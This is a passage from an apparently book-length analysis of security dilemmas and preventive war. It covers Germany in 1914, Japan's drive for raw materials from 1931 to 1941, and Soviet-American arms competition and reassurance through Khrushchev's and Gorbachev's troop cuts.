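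Fearon doesn't think preventive reasoning caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria impose its will on Serbia. In his view, fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to gamble on this.

### Did generals misjudge the offense?

Van Evera blames the war largely on a "cult of the offensive," the same mistaken belief in the attacker's advantage that Jervis saw in Europe's leaders before 1914. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to justify this belief with arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more, so Foch concluded that faster guns help the attack. But he left out trenches, which make defenders much harder to hit than men running across a field, and this difference matters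 more as guns fire faster.

If Van Evera is right, the belief that attackers had the advantage made almost every other danger worse. Russia's growth threatened Germany only if a larger army could conquer it, and mobilizing late was dangerous only if the enemy could use the delay to break through. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government in July 1914 that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russian and French leaders also thought Germany could mobilize secretly, although in practice each side detected the other's major preparations within about a day or two. Even so, Van Evera thinks the war was pre-emptive only to a modest degree, and Fearon notes that worries about striking first appeared late in the crisis.

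In Van Evera's evidence, private warnings such as Joffre's are more convincing than public statements. The Kaiser told departing troops in August that they would be home before the leaves fell, but a ruler would probably tell his army that whatever he believed. Trachtenberg, however, finds that the German military did not expect a short war and was not very confident of victory. Moltke himself thought that a general war would ruin European civilization for decades. This evidence weakens Van Evera's argument without refuting it, because a general can expect a ruinous war and still think an early attack is his best chance.

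Jack Snyder (not the Snyder who criticized Mearsheimer) traced the offensive plans to the interests of the general staffs, which gained prestige and independence from civilians by planning for decisive victories. The main reply, Scott Sagan's *1914 Revisited* (included in a Belfer Center reader on offense-defense theory), argued that alliances required offensive plans. If Russia had simply waited behind its border, Germany could have used almost its whole army against France. The concern was real, since Russia's invasion of East Prussia in August 1914 led Moltke to send east two army corps that he badly needed in France. But France needed help within weeks only if a German attack could defeat it within weeks. If everyone had trusted trenches and machine guns to stop an attack, the allies could have waited longer for one another.

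If 1914 was a good year for Germany to fight because Russia was growing stronger, it should have been a bad year for Russia. Yet Jack Snyder argues in *Better Now Than Later* (2014) that all the continental powers saw it as a favorable moment. He attributes this to domestic politics and anxiety about allies, and thinks it shows the limits of explanations like Fearon's. The political scientist Jack Levy responded in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy, 2015).

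### Did Germany want the war?

The political scientist Dale Copeland has a simpler explanation. He argues that Russia and France would have preferred to keep the peace until at least 1917, when Russia's preparations would be complete. They accepted war in 1914 because they had concluded that Germany was determined to have one, and they wanted to fight it together. Copeland explains his disagreement with Trachtenberg by ranking the outcomes German leaders might have preferred in the summer of 1914.

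| German preference | According to Trachtenberg | According to Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| First | A local war against Serbia | A continental war with Austria's support |
| Second | A negotiated settlement | A local war against Serbia |
| Third | No change | A negotiated settlement |
| Fourth | A continental war with Austria's support | No change |
| Last | A continental war without allies | A continental war without allies |

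Trachtenberg's ranking implies that German leaders risked a general war to get something smaller, and that the gamble failed. On Copeland's ranking, they wanted the general war because they believed peace would slowly destroy Germany's position.

Copeland's best evidence is a comparison with the winter of 1912–13. During the First Balkan War, Russia and Austria mobilized against each other, much as they did in 1914, but Germany told Austria to hold back. Copeland says German leaders were waiting for their military buildup and for the widening of the Kiel Canal, which would let large warships move between the Baltic and the North Sea. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1, 1914, while talks were still going on and weeks before the German army would be ready to attack Russia. He argues that Bethmann and Moltke wanted to prevent a last-minute settlement. That same day, after a report that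 Britain might keep France neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off too.

This is strong evidence about Moltke but less conclusive about the rest of the government. Van Evera reads Germany's peace efforts after July 29 as a late attempt to reverse course once it became clear that Britain would not stay neutral. If he is right, German leaders would have welcomed a war against France and Russia but preferred peace to a war that also included Britain.

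Copeland still thinks fear drove the decision. The political scientist Keir Lieber disagrees. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), he observes that the main ideas of defensive realism came largely from this one war, and argues that newer historical research undermines them. On his account, German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe. They expected it to be long and bloody, had no Schlieffen Plan for a quick victory, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If Lieber is right, 1914 supports offensive realism much better than it supports the spiral model.

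Jack Snyder defended defensive realism in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). Defensive realists can accept much of what Lieber says. They hold that bids for dominance usually fail, and Germany's did. A government may also seek dominance out of fear, believing that nothing less will keep it safe.

A memorandum that Bethmann approved in September 1914, five weeks into the war, gives some support to this reply. It stated the general aim of the war as security for Germany in the west and east "for all imaginable time." To achieve this, Germany would weaken France so much that it could never again be a great power, and push Russia as far back from the German border as possible. Because the memorandum dates from after the war began, it can't prove what Bethmann wanted in July. But anyone who demands safety from every future danger will find it hard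 to leave any neighbor strong. The plan for France would have been much the same whether the motive was fear or ambition.

Germany eventually achieved its aim in the east. Revolution overthrew the Russian monarchy in 1917, and in March 1918 the new Bolshevik government signed a treaty giving up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands. By then Germany was also at war with the United States, and it had to leave dozens of divisions in the east to control the territory it had won. It surrendered in the west eight months after the treaty.

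## Japan from 1931 to 1941: conquest for raw materials

Japanese officers who studied World War I concluded that a country dependent on imports could lose a long war before it was invaded. Germany had asked for an armistice in 1918 while its armies were still in France and Belgium. By then an Allied blockade had left Germans hungry and German factories short of metals, rubber and oil. Japan itself bought most of its oil and much of its iron and copper abroad, largely from the United States and the British Empire.

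Major Tetsuzan Nagata, who spent seven years in Europe during and after the First World War, came to believe that whole nations, not only their armies, would fight future wars. *Planning for War* (Smethurst, 2020) describes the study groups that Nagata and other ambitious staff officers organized in the 1920s. At a meeting in March 1928, members agreed that Japan needed complete political control of Manchuria, in northeastern China, to prepare for war with the Soviet Union. When asked whether Japan had to take Manchuria for its resources, Hideki Tojo, who would become prime minister in 1941, answered, "Exactly." The officers thought the United States had no need to fight in Asia because it was the size of a continent and could live on what it produced.

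By this standard, a country is safe only if it needs nothing an enemy could withhold. The United States nearly met the standard within its own borders, but Japan could meet it only by taking other people's land.

Korekiyo Takahashi, who served seven times as finance minister, thought the plan would make Japan weaker. Japan needed its limited capital to buy raw materials, especially American oil, so it could not afford to spend heavily on developing Manchuria. He wanted Japan to compete with the United States and Britain through trade, since it would lose a war against them. Young army officers murdered him in February 1936.

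### From Manchuria to Indochina

On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a stretch of their own railway, blamed the Chinese, and used it as a pretext for conquering the region. They wanted its coal and iron and a base against the Soviet Union. But the conquest gave Japan a long border with the Soviet Union to defend, and by late 1941 it kept 700,000 soldiers in Manchuria. The new mines and steelworks needed foreign machinery, and nobody had found much oil there. The huge Daqing oil field in northern Manchuria was not discovered until 1959.

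Japan turned next to north China, which had coal, iron ore and cotton, and where a hostile Chinese government could threaten Manchuria. In 1935 Japanese officers forced the Chinese to accept a neutral zone along the Manchurian border and then set up a puppet government near Beijing. Smethurst suggests that the officers also wanted promotion. The colonel who arranged the neutral zone became a general, and a Japanese consul wrote in his diary that officers in north China wanted promotions like those their colleagues in Manchuria were getting.

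In July 1937 a skirmish outside Beijing grew into a full war with China. General Kanji Ishiwara, who had helped plan the seizure of Manchuria, argued against sending more troops. He said that the rest of China was crowded farmland with few of the resources Japan lacked, and that a war there would use up men and materials Japan needed against the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and most of the army leadership overruled him, expecting a victory within months. Four years later, 180,000 Japanese soldiers had died in China and the army still had no way to end the war.

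The war also used oil. An article from CIMSEC, a maritime security organization, reports that Japan's yearly consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to more than 32 million in 1941. Japan had sought self-sufficiency through conquest, but after ten years it needed about 50 percent more oil, most of it from the United States.

Japanese leaders blamed China's resistance partly on supplies from abroad. After Germany defeated France in 1940, Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina, which closed one of the supply routes, and signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. These moves led the United States to cut off more of Japan's own supplies. It had already restricted sales of aviation fuel and some scrap iron. It now banned sales of all scrap iron, then iron ore and steel, and in early 1941 copper, of which it supplied 80 percent of Japan's needs.

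Japan tried to stockpile what it could still buy. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) explains that this fell short because Japan lacked gold, ships and storage space, and because the European war kept it from importing the machinery it needed to make its own materials. In June 1941, Japan's ally Germany invaded the Soviet Union, closing Japan's last overland route to Europe and cutting off the goods that had reached it across Siberia.

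That same month, talks about buying more oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, broke down. Japan responded by occupying southern Indochina, from which it could threaten the Dutch. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar Japanese history, the American oil embargo that followed completely surprised the government and the high command. But *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, from the same series, reports that leaders had put the chance of an economic break at even odds or a little less. If so, they knowingly risked their main supply of oil to pressure a smaller supplier.

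President Franklin Roosevelt had offered an alternative on 24 July. Konoe's memoir, included in the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*, records the terms: if Japan withdrew from Indochina, five powers including Japan would guarantee Indochina's neutrality, and Japan would have guaranteed access to Indochinese goods. Japan replied that it would leave after settling the war in China, and asked for American help in getting Dutch oil. The offer would have kept other powers from using Indochina against Japan, but left Japan dependent on American goodwill.

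Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, argues that he meant to let some oil through because he expected a complete embargo to drive Japan into the Dutch East Indies. Officials who thought that no rational Japanese leader would choose war refused every license, and Roosevelt let the embargo stand when he learned of it. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from soon after the First World War. On either account, Nagata's generation was right that a supplier could use oil as a weapon, but the United States did so only after Japan had been expanding for ten years.

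### How long the oil would last

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and the United States supplied 75 to 80 percent of those imports, so roughly 70 percent of the oil Japan used was American. Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels, including 29 million reserved for the navy. At the 1941 rate of consumption, the stockpile would last about 20 months, which fits Record's figure of 18 to 24 months. A major campaign would shorten that considerably.

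Leaders in Tokyo received more alarming estimates. In July the Planning Board calculated that, not counting fuel the armed forces had already received, Japan would need new supplies of heavy oil within about six weeks and of aviation fuel within one to five months. In September the board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, told an Imperial Conference, a meeting held before the emperor, that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Tojo later said the military would run out in two years. The estimates were apparently based on different stocks and rates of use, but each implied that Japan would be unable to fight after a certain date.

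*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) also gave a timetable for war. If Japan took the key points in Southeast Asia within three or four months, it could obtain some oil after about six months and make full use of the region after two years. War in December would therefore bring the first oil in about June, just as the reserve ran out. The fighting would also tie up so much shipping that Japanese production would fall by about half.

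### The conferences of 1941

Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the same conference on 6 September that Japan was growing weaker every day while American preparations advanced rapidly, and that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it hard to resist (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, 1941). He did not promise victory, because Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will to fight, and even winning a great naval battle would not end the war. He hoped that Japan could seize the resource areas quickly and hold out, after which the result would depend on the nation's total strength and on events elsewhere.

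This was the preventive reasoning that Moltke had used in 1914, but it was based on better figures. In late 1941 Japan's navy had 70 percent of the tonnage of the United States Navy. Japanese planners correctly projected from both countries' building programs that the ratio would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

In late October, ministers and service chiefs discussed a list of questions about the coming war. In their *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), they expected little help from Germany and saw no way to force the United States to submit. They thought waiting until March 1942 would be better diplomatically, because Germany would have weakened the Soviet Union and Britain further by then. But they judged that the delay would make an offensive militarily impossible, so they recommended war by early December.

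Japan's leaders debated the alternatives again on 1 and 2 November. The main record is *Testimony by War Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, which he gave while on trial for his life, so he had reason to make the decision look forced. He said some participants wanted to avoid war even if negotiations failed, finish the war in China and make synthetic oil. Others replied that it would take four to seven years to reach the four million tons a year that Japan needed.

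Waiting may not have been as hopeless as they said. If synthetic output had risen steadily from nothing to the full requirement over four years, Japan would have needed about two years' worth of oil from its reserves, which held about 20 months' worth. Ending the war in China would have saved more oil. If the rise had taken seven years, Japan would have needed three and a half years' worth. But even the four-year estimate assumed that Japan would give up much of its weapons production, which the army and navy refused to do while they were fighting in China.

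The conference chose to continue negotiating while preparing to attack. JACAR, an archive of Japanese official records, summarizes Japan's next proposal in *The 7th Imperial Conference*. Japan offered to withdraw most troops from China within two years of a peace treaty but to keep some in northern China, in Mongolia and on the island of Hainan for about 25 years. The United States insisted on complete withdrawal from China and Indochina. On 12 October, according to JACAR, Konoe had raised the possibility of withdrawing from China. Tojo, then war minister, strongly opposed it, and Konoe resigned four days later.

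Japan's leaders had ruled out withdrawing from China, much as Russian ministers had ruled out retreating from the steppe. Without that decision, they would not have had to choose between slow decline and a war they might lose. They had some reason to distrust an American promise, because once Japan had left China, the United States could have restored the embargo and demanded that Japan give up Manchuria or Korea too. The Americans also had reason to distrust Japan, which could have rebuilt its oil stocks and attacked later.

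### Which disaster were they trying to avoid?

In its documents, Japan justified the war on grounds of "self-existence and self-defense." But its minimum demands of 6 September included an end to American and British aid to China and freedom to settle the war there largely on its own terms. Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" if it did nothing. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's advisory council, said that giving in would sacrifice the gains of Japan's wars since the 1890s. Both men were defending Japan's rank and empire as well as its survival.

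The choice between war and withdrawal depends on which of these a government puts first. The following probabilities are invented.

| Outcome to avoid | Probability if Japan accepts American terms | Probability if Japan fights |
|---|---|---|
| Japan stops being a great power | 95% | 80% |
| A foreign army occupies Japan | 5% | 50% |

A safety-first agent trying to avoid the first outcome would go to war even though it expected to lose, just as Roy's investor bought the riskier fund once he set his disaster level high enough. An agent trying to avoid occupation would withdraw from China.

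Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic ruin together dictated the decision. He cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who objects to calling it irrational because leaders at the conferences debated long and painfully between two repugnant alternatives. Sagan is right about the debate, but it had large gaps. Record finds that leaders refused to discuss openly what defeat would bring. They also assumed that attacking only British and Dutch colonies would still bring the United States into the war, without considering how hard it might have been for Roosevelt to persuade Congress to declare war.

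### Economic fear, coalitions and opportunity

Michael Barnhart gives the fullest account of the search for self-sufficiency in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987). *Economic Concerns and Bureaucratic Politics in Japan's Interwar Years*, a paper from an MIT course, summarizes his two causes as leaders' belief that economic vulnerability was Japan's main security problem and the bitter rivalry between the army and navy. Barnhart gives the rivalry more weight than Japan's economic condition or American pressure. The 1928 meeting supports the first cause, because officers were planning to take Manchuria for its resources before the Depression and long before any embargo. But a shortage of raw materials does not explain why Japan prepared to fight the Soviet Union and the United States while it was still fighting China.

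Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) attributes Japan's expansion to domestic politics. When a few organized groups share power, they can trade support for each other's expansion, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose six groups share all costs equally. The army gains 5 from a northern program and the navy gains 5 from a southern one, and each program costs 12, or 2 per group. If both go ahead, the army and the navy each come out ahead by 1, while the country as a whole loses 14. To win public support, the groups then spread what Snyder calls myths, such as the idea that one small loss will bring down the whole empire, and some of the groups come to believe them.

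Official Japanese policy since 1909 had been to fight only one country at a time, but the army prepared for Russia and the navy for the United States, and their staffs could never agree on which enemy came first. In August 1941 the navy wanted to advance on Southeast Asia through the Philippines, and the army wanted to go through Malaya. They agreed to do both at once. This made military sense, because either territory would have grown stronger while Japan attacked the other. The navy's silence about its doubts over war with the United States is harder to defend. Its budget depended on the American threat, and the army saw no reason to worry about such a war as long as the navy did not say plainly that it would lose.

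Snyder's theory is less able to explain why Konoe and other civilians backed the war in China in 1937, or why much of the public resented Western arrogance. Without logrolling, Japan might still have tried to control Manchuria, but it probably would not have taken on so many enemies at once.

Dale Copeland, who argued that Germany wanted war in 1914, emphasizes what governments expect from future trade. As a review from H-Diplo/ISSF explains, he thinks liberals are right that trade can encourage peace and realists are right that dependence can lead to war, depending on whether a state expects the trade to last. Suppose that trade is worth 10 to a state while it continues and that losing it would cost 20, because factories built for imported materials would stand idle. If the state thinks trade will continue with probability p, the expected value of relying on it is

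10p − 20(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. (The numbers are again invented.) A state that is 90 percent sure of its suppliers does well by trading. One that is only 50 percent sure may want to seize the supplies while it still can.

This explains the timing of 1941 better than Snyder's theory does, since the embargo reduced p almost to zero. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that such theories do not trace trade expectations to objective features of the international system. Japan's expectations worsened largely because of its own conduct, since each conquest gave its suppliers another reason to stop selling. Hu (2021) describes Copeland's theory as including a "trade-security dilemma," in which one state's efforts to protect its supplies and another's trade restrictions make each other worse. In this case Japan contributed more than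 the United States, which kept selling it oil through four years of war in China.

Mearsheimer treats Japan as a rational opportunist that expanded when its neighbors were weak. Japan did wait until France had fallen before moving into Indochina. It also put off its plans to fight the Soviet Union after Soviet tanks and artillery crushed a Japanese force at Nomonhan, on the Manchurian border, in August 1939, and the two countries signed a neutrality pact in 1941. The defeat stopped Japan's expansion to the north, but not elsewhere. Opportunism does not explain the attack on the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial strength. Mearsheimer argues that by then the Americans had left Japan with only bad choices. That may make the last decision rational, but Japan's leaders had helped to create those choices, and Takahashi and Ishiwara had warned them against doing so.

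### When conquest uses up what it supplies

A country that conquers land for a raw material has to spend some of that material on taking, guarding and developing the land. Let s be the amount that each conquest supplies and c the amount it uses up. A country that began by importing n must then import

n − (s − c)x

after x conquests. Its imports fall only if s is larger than c. For oil, Manchuria and China supplied almost nothing, while garrisons, trucks, aircraft and ships used more every year. Some of the increase in Japan's consumption would have come anyway from ordinary industrial growth, but the war in China clearly added to it. The formula used earlier for the safest amount of expansion assumed that each new province reduces the outside danger at least a little. Some of Japan's conquests increased it, even before anyone resisted, by making Japan more vulnerable to an embargo.

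The Dutch East Indies produced about 65 million barrels of oil a year, twice what Japan used, but the oil lay some 3,000 miles from Tokyo. To protect the route, Japan decided it had to take Malaya and the Philippines, and it attacked the American fleet in Hawaii to keep the fleet from interfering. The Planning Board had warned in July that shipping was the bottleneck, and that Japan would lose ships faster than it could build them unless it won control of sea and air at once.

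Japan captured the oil fields in early 1942 and quickly got many of the wells working again. It brought home about 10 million barrels that year and between 14 and 15 million in 1943, less than half of what it had used in 1941. American submarines and aircraft then sank its tankers, and shipments fell to about 5 million barrels in 1944 and almost nothing in 1945. By the end of the war the government had schoolchildren digging up pine roots to make aviation fuel.

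## The Soviet-American arms race and how it ended

Germany's invasion in 1941 led to the deaths of about 27 million Soviet citizens. A German army had now come east through Poland twice in less than thirty years, and Joseph Stalin wanted governments in Eastern Europe that would never help Germany invade again. By 1948 he had a belt of satellite states, and the United States had become a rival. The two countries spent the next forty years preparing for a war that they never fought.

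### The buffer in Eastern Europe

At first Western leaders thought it reasonable for Stalin to want a buffer. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, writes that President Roosevelt would have accepted loose Soviet control of the region. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1945 that Russia should get "the security she is entitled to" while Poland recovered its independence. Finland later had roughly this kind of arrangement, governing itself but avoiding policies that might threaten the Soviet Union.

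Jervis doubts that this could have worked elsewhere in Eastern Europe. Most people there were deeply hostile to the Soviet Union, so free elections would probably have produced unfriendly governments, and Stalin tolerated almost no dissent. He could rely on the buffer only if he controlled it, and that control alarmed the West. American officials feared that local communists would take power in Western Europe through elections, subversion and unrest, but they did not really expect a Soviet invasion until the Korean War began in 1950. In 1949 the United States and eleven other countries formed NATO. West Germany joined in 1955 and began to rearm, which was the danger the buffer was supposed to prevent.

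Soviet leaders needed a large army to control their satellite states, but they kept more troops than that required and organized them to attack. The Soviet archives have yielded no serious plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe, but Western governments could see only the Soviet forces, not the intentions behind them. The United States responded with more nuclear weapons and more ways to use them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn.

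Jervis thinks this was only partly a spiral. Stalin also pressured Turkey and Iran, and he approved North Korea's attack on South Korea, which is hard to explain as defense. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, admitted in 1957 that shortsighted Soviet policies had pushed Turkey and Iran toward the Americans and the British. Soviet leaders believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so a guarantee of the existing borders would not have satisfied them. American leaders would gladly have kept those borders, but they thought this impossible, so they tried to weaken the Soviet Union wherever they could. As Jervis puts it, "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains."

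### Weapons that made both sides safe

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. By 1960 the United States had about 18,600 warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. Outside estimates put the Soviet peak at about 40,000 in 1986.

Neither side needed nearly this many to deter an attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 95 percent of the victim's. The victim would still have 50, enough to destroy 50 cities, so the attacker would gain nothing. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability. Two rivals can both have it, though only one can have the larger army. The Soviet Union had it by the mid-1960s.

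Missile defense threatened each side's ability to retaliate. Suppose one side builds interceptors that can shoot down 50 missiles. They would be nearly useless against an attack by 1,000, but if that side struck first and left the other with only 50 missiles, they could stop the retaliation. The interceptors would therefore be most useful to a side that struck first, and the other side would have to build more missiles to be sure of getting through.

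In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed not to build missile defenses covering their whole territories. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States built one in North Dakota and soon shut it down. Each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Satellites were adequate for this because the large radars that a national defense needed took years to build and were hard to hide.

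The arms race continued after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A separate agreement that year froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. If a missile carries ten warheads, and destroying an enemy missile in its silo takes two, then one missile can destroy five. Striking first looked advantageous again, at least against silos, although missile submarines remained very hard to find.

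Both countries had a possible stopping point, but for twenty years neither stopped there. Jervis finds that after the mid-1960s their leaders had "nightmares of inferiority," which their armed forces encouraged, and were not seeking superiority to bully each other. American leaders also believed that retreat in one place would invite attacks elsewhere, so they felt they had to compete even in countries of little value to them. Civilians who wanted superiority saw it partly as insurance in case deterrence failed. A safety-first agent would find this insurance attractive, but it would also have to consider that an enemy who feared for its missiles might launch them early.

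### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse its procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. President Ronald Reagan had called it an "evil empire" and proposed a national missile defense. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders to look for signs of a surprise attack.

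People still disagree about how dangerous NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise was. The US president's intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". It noted that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert, and that some had apparently loaded nuclear bombs onto their aircraft. The historian Simon Miles thinks the war scare is largely a myth, because Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and knew what it was. American intelligence analysts had also judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war.

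The evidence that Soviet leaders nearly launched an attack is weak, but the evidence for a precautionary alert is better. An officer who thinks the other side is probably only holding an exercise may still load his aircraft in case he is wrong. Leonard Perroots, an American general, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If he had advised raising it, each side would have seen the other preparing.

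That month Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. He had noticed what Butterfield called the other side's counter-fear.

Fear of nuclear war also made leaders careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Jervis thinks that Kennedy probably did not have to do this and that Khrushchev could probably have demanded more, but neither wanted to take the risk.

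### Concessions that a greedy state would not make

Reagan could have told the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them, but a greedy government would have said the same. Kydd (2000) presents a formal theory of "costly signals," which are concessions that a greedy state would not make. Kydd shows that two trustworthy states can use these signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate.

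Suppose that two states each decide whether to cut their forces. The payoffs are those that Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use to present Kydd's model. (The troop numbers below are invented.)

| | The other state also cuts | The other state keeps its forces |
|---|---|---|
| **A security seeker cuts** | 2 | −1 |
| **A security seeker keeps its forces** | 1 | 0 |
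| **A greedy state cuts** | 1 | −1 |
| **A greedy state keeps its forces** | 2 | 0 |

The states first decide, at the same time, whether to make an initial cut. After seeing each other's choice, they decide whether to cut 400,000 soldiers. The table shows the payoffs for this second cut. Payoffs for the initial cut are proportional to its size, so we multiply those in the table by a, which is 0.5 if the initial cut is 200,000 soldiers. Each state thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is a security seeker.

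If a state's initial cut leads the other state to trust it, there is a one in four chance that the other will then make the large cut. That is worth 2 both to a security seeker, which will cut as well, and to a greedy state, which will keep its army and take advantage. Either type can therefore expect to gain 0.5 from being trusted.

But the initial cut costs them different amounts. A security seeker is better off by 1 if the other state cuts too and worse off by 1 if it doesn't, so at odds of one to three it loses 0.5a on average. A greedy state is worse off by 1 in both cases, because it also gives up a chance to exploit the other, so it loses a. In total:

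security seeker's gain from the initial cut = 0.5 − 0.5a

greedy state's gain from the initial cut = 0.5 − a

| Initial cut | Security seeker's gain | Greedy state's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Both would cut, so the cut proves nothing |
| 300,000 | 0.125 | −0.25 | Only the security seeker cuts, so the cut is convincing |
| 500,000 | −0.125 | −0.75 | Neither cuts |

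Any initial cut between 200,000 and 400,000 would work. The less the states trust each other, the smaller the first cut has to be. If there is one chance in ten that the other state is a security seeker, the convincing range is 80,000 to 100,000. If there is one chance in a hundred, it is roughly 8,000 to 8,160.

Kydd shows that some such range always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. This is a good reply to offensive realists, who hold that any concession a frightened state dares to make will be too small to prove anything. But very distrustful governments would have to choose the size of the cut more precisely than any real government could.

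Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for payoffs of up to two dollars a round. As Kydd predicted, pairs of security seekers cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar or two are not much like foreign ministers, but governments may well cooperate even less, because ministers have more to lose by trusting the wrong person.

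### Khrushchev's cuts

Khrushchev announced cuts of 640,000 troops in 1955, 1.2 million in 1956, 300,000 in 1958 and another 1.2 million in 1960. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that Khrushchev sincerely wanted both better relations with the West and more money and workers for the civilian economy. The West had long cited the size of the Soviet army as the main threat to Europe, so he had reason to expect a response.

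Soviet troop cuts in 1956 did not reassure American officials, for several reasons. The Soviet Union had never published the size of its forces, so nobody could tell how much a cut mattered. President Eisenhower observed that the Soviets were only doing what the United States had already done. The US Army had shrunk from 1.5 million soldiers to 1.1 million since the Korean War, because nuclear weapons could replace some of them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the Soviet economy could not support so many troops. He also called manpower "the most meaningless thing to talk about," since trained men could quickly return to the army.

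In Kydd's terms, these officials were saying that a greedy state would have made the same cut. The objection was fair, and Khrushchev's other actions made it look stronger. He threatened to use nuclear weapons during the Suez crisis of 1956, crushed the Hungarian uprising that autumn, and in 1958 gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin.

The Americans took the 1960 cut more seriously. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, reported that it would bring Soviet forces down to about 2.4 million. This was below the 2.5 million that an American study had just recommended as the minimum for the United States. Over the next year, intelligence analysts saw the Soviet army shrink from 175 divisions to about 140. But by then Washington was worrying about missiles. It expected the Soviet Union to have, by 1961, between 140 and 200 missiles that could reach the United States, although only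 four were operational in early 1960.

Bowen thinks officials believe a concession when they see a foreign leader risking his own position to make it. Khrushchev was dismissing 250,000 officers, and the army was furious, which helps explain why the Americans accepted that the cut was real. Kydd's theory better explains why the cut changed so little. A state that relied on missiles could give up soldiers and still threaten its neighbors. The cut was also easy to reverse, and Khrushchev suspended it in July 1961, during another crisis over Berlin.

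Inspections might have helped. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and the Soviets refused. The United States sent spy planes instead, and the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, shortly before a summit that then collapsed. Khrushchev had a reason to refuse inspection even if he had no cheating to hide. Inspectors would have found out how few missiles he had, when he was relying on an exaggerated idea of them to protect a smaller army. Montgomery finds the same difficulty here as in the Anglo-German naval race: a state that proves its motives are peaceful usually leaves itself more exposed to an aggressor.

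### Gorbachev's cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also accepted American inspectors at Soviet bases and permanently outside a missile factory. His predecessors had refused such inspections for thirty years.

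Greiner writes in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the treaty would have been impossible if the two leaders had not come to trust each other. Yet their trust had limits, since they insisted on the most intrusive inspections the superpowers had ever accepted. Allowing the inspections was itself reassuring, because a government that planned to cheat would have had much more to lose from them.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total. He would also withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with equipment for crossing rivers. The Soviet Union would have needed these forces to invade Western Europe, and it used them to control its satellites. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) traces part of the thinking behind the cuts to Lutz Unterseher, a West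 German researcher whose work on defensive armies had reached Gorbachev's advisers.

American officials believed the announcement, but they did not immediately conclude that the Soviet Union was no longer a threat. According to Bowen, they worried that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev and reverse his changes. Defying his own generals had made his promise more convincing, but it had also made him more likely to be removed. The worry was reasonable, since hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991.

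Bowen finds that President George H. W. Bush began to change his view of Soviet intentions when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. Gorbachev had already given better evidence of those intentions than the meeting did, by letting communist governments fall across Eastern Europe in the preceding months. A greedy state would have been very unlikely to allow this, and so would a security-seeking state that still believed it needed Eastern Europe as a buffer.

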